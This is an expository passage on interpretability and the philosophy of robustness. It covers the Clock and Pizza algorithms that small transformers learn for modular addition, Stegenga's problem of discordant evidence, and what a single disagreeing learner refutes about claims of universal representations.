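An unmatched feature may still be real. If real features appear in half of all training runs and spurious ones in a tenth, a feature's absence from another run multiplies the odds that it is real by 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56. The results do count against the idea that there is one correct list of features that any such autoencoder will find.

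### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers can sometimes work out the whole procedure a very small network uses to produce an answer. A popular test case is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In early 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that a small transformer had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. They add up to 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, where 1 is.

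Later that year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a similar network also placed the numbers around circles, but then took the midpoint of the two inputs. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, at 15 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, which is the answer 1. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza algorithm, because the regions around these lines look like slices, and called the earlier one the Clock.

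The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a circle of 12 numbers, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network gets around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In the experiments, which used 59 numbers, it was right 32.8 per cent of the time with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

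This weakness also helps to tell the algorithms apart. If the inputs are *a* and *b*, and *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, then for one circle the score for a candidate answer *c* is

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

In a Pizza network, the score for the correct answer therefore depends on how far apart the inputs are. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

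The main difference between the two networks was that the Clock network could adjust its attention and the Pizza network could not. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much a transformer draws on each part of its input. Both networks arranged their representations of single numbers in circles but used those circles differently, so comparing only the representations would have missed the disagreement.

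Many took such results as evidence against universality. Another group had proposed a single algorithm for both modular addition and combining permutations (ways of reordering a list), but later work on permutations found a different mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more general procedure.

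McCracken and colleagues compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem. Several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. They say the networks do something similar but less exact. Each neuron responds to a set of answers that are close together on one of the circles, and the network combines several circles to single out the correct answer.

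The account that restores agreement predicts that the number of different circles a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the number of values it has to add. McCracken and colleagues found this growth in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler ones without attention. Because the prediction could have failed, the account is more than a description vague enough to make any two procedures look alike. Real differences remain, since some networks with a single hidden layer use every possible circle. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and a claim about all networks has to cover those too.

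Researchers who ask whether two networks agree therefore have to say at what level. These networks represent the numbers in the same circular arrangement, which reflects a fact about modular addition. But they use different methods to calculate with it, and nothing about arithmetic makes one method preferable to the other.

### Stegenga's problem

In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009), the philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues that disagreement exposes a serious weakness in robustness arguments. He grants that agreement between independent methods is valuable, but argues that it is rare. He thinks philosophers focus on successes such as Perrin's and overlook the many inquiries in which the methods never agreed. When methods conflict, he says, scientists have no principled way to combine their results, and robustness is "worse than useless" because using several methods created the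 problem.

His example is influenza. In 2009, most clinicians believed it spread through close contact, because outbreaks did not show the scattered pattern of airborne diseases. Some virologists thought it could travel through the air, and pointed to mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane. Health officials had to decide whether hospital staff needed cheap surgical masks or expensive filtering ones. British guidelines cited the "balance of evidence" without explaining how anyone had weighed it.

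Stegenga distinguishes *inconsistency*, in which one method supports a claim and another supports its denial, from *incongruity*, in which the results are so different in kind that it is unclear whether they conflict. Learners can produce both. Two vision models may disagree about whether there are two groups of birds, while a third model, trained on song, may arrange the same birds along a smooth scale of pitch. Whether the third result conflicts with either of the others depends on how the researcher assumes pitch relates to species.

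One reply to Stegenga's objection is that probability theory does provide a way to combine conflicting results. Stegenga and Menon themselves multiply likelihood ratios for independent evidence, and the rule works for misses as well as reports. Lehtinen has proposed rules for how modellers and experimenters should update their probabilities after new results. But such rules don't supply the numbers they combine. In the bird example, the same four reports and one miss had ratios from 0.92 to 11.6, depending on judgements about the dissenter that the votes could not settle. Stegenga's objection therefore overstates the problem in principle but describes the practical difficulty well.

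Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, replies that robustness also matters as an aim of inquiry. Scientists who want their methods to agree have a reason to find out why they disagree. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros recommend tracing each result through every step from the raw data to the final claim to find where the two lines of work diverge. Houkes and colleagues think this may be the main use of comparing very different kinds of model, because a result that fails to reappear can reveal an assumption nobody had noticed.

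These replies are persuasive when applied to learners, because a researcher who knows how a network was trained can retrain it with one change at a time, whereas nobody can rerun an influenza outbreak that way.

Looking for causes can also lead researchers to dismiss unwelcome results, since four of the five causes in the table would leave the majority's answer standing. Philip Fitz-James, who named the mesosome, argued from the agreement of several methods even though some of his evidence conflicted. According to the historian Nicolas Rasmussen, the conflicting results were explained away as differences in experimental setup. A researcher can guard against this by deciding what would count as a fair test of the fifth learner before seeing its answer.

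### What one dissenter refutes

A single capable learner that disagrees with the others refutes any claim about all learners. For example, if the claim is that every competent network trained on these photographs will separate the two species, a network that passes the sensitivity tests but does not separate them is a counterexample, however many other networks do. The same network does not refute the claim that a wide range of learners converge, or that models tend to become more alike as they improve, because both claims allow exceptions.

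Wentworth's hypothesis allows a learner to lack a concept but not to have a slightly different version of it. A network that never separates the birds is therefore less of a problem for the hypothesis than one that separates them at a slightly different beak length and keeps that boundary however long it trains. The second network would be evidence that this category, at least, is not a natural abstraction in Wentworth's sense.

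Disagreement between learners can't refute a theorem, such as Wentworth and Lorell's on natural latents. If two learners don't match in the way the theorem implies, they don't meet its assumptions.

When one learner misses a category that the others found, the category usually remains likely to be real. If five independent reports had raised that probability to 99.6 per cent, a miss by a sixth learner, equally capable and independent, would lower it only to 97 per cent.

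By 1975 many physicists had concluded that Weber had not detected gravitational waves, partly because his results implied that the universe was using up its energy implausibly fast. Other laboratories had looked for the waves and found nothing, which gave physicists good reason to doubt his detector but not the existence of the waves, which the LIGO observatory detected in 2015.
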